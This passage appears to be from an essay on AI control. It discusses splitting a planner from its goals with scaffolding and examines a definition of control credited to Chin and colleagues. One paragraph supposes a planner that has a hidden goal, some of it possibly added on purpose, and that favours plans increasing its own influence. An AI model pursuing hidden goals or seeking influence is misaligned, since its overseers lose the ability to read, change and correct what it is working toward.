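| Everything except goals | Goals | The executor of a will |

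AI could make such divisions cleaner. A planning system could be a function, a = P(s, g), that takes a situation s and a goal g and returns an action a. If the woman enters "the machine is broken" and "get coffee", it returns "walk to the shop". If she changes the goal to "get caffeine", it returns "make tea". The function does nothing between requests, so she has no earlier errand to cancel, and nothing in the function needs to prefer one goal over another.

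The separation is less complete if software calls the function again after every step. This software, called scaffolding, passes information between the parts and carries out the plans. Together with the planner, it could keep looking for coffee as persistently as a single agent would, though neither part is an agent alone. The advantage is that the goal is still a separate piece of text or data that someone can read and replace. The woman loses this advantage if she can't change the goal while the scaffolding is running.

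The planner might also favour plans that serve a goal of its own. In principle it doesn't need one, just as a homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to burgle anyone. But developers might find it hard to train a powerful planner without giving it some goals, and someone might deliberately add a hidden one. A planner that never suggested breaking the law would also be biased, but it seems much less dangerous than one whose plans tended to increase its own influence.

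Separating the parts may also make them less effective. An agent's goal affects what it needs to notice, and a good plan may include finding out more. A system that supplies understanding therefore has to be given the goal, and the planner has to be able to query it. Each exchange takes time and may lose information, as when a new consultant has to learn how a company works. Components that have developed together will probably outperform an arbitrary combination, but nobody knows by how much. If separate parts are much less efficient, developers will have an incentive to combine them even if the result is harder to control.

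### Who is in control, and of what

An executor has almost complete freedom of action, but the person who made the will may still get what she wanted. Chin and colleagues therefore define someone as in control if they can set goals that they have a plausible chance of achieving, and then achieve them reliably. This definition does not mention power over a subsystem. The goals must require some action, so humanity does not control the sunrise just because the sun rises every day.

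By this definition, a controller must be able to set and change goals. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and enough variety to deal with disturbances. The goals of any subsystems must also be sufficiently aligned with its own. The delivery company can meet all these requirements without deciding how its drivers steer.

Goals form a hierarchy, from ideals and long-term strategies down to routine operations, and a failure at one level does not always spread. If a truck breaks down, the company can send another, and the parcels may still arrive on time. But refusing to change a minor goal can ruin a major one. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who finds the road to the airport blocked. If he changes his route or books a later flight, he can save most of his holiday. If he insists on the original route, he misses the flight and loses the whole holiday. Likewise, the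 driver's instructions may help the company in the morning but hurt it by the afternoon if snow closes the road.

Subsystems can also work against each other while each serves the company. One manager may dismiss staff to cut costs while another hires staff to raise output, like two heat pumps with different reference values. And a company can lose control even when every part of it is working well. For example, a driver who steals his truck and everything in it takes control from the company by setting his own goal and achieving it.

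Under this definition, we have to ask who is in control and of which goal. The definition also implies that people could keep an AI system obedient and still lose control of things they care about, for example if the system was too weak to do what they needed. But Chin and colleagues let context determine what counts as plausible and reliable, so two observers may disagree about whether a company is in control. A more serious problem is that people can adjust their goals to suit their delegates. If drivers refused to go to certain towns and the company stopped accepting parcels for them, it would still be setting attainable goals and achieving them, so it would meet the definition even though its drivers were in effect choosing its goals.
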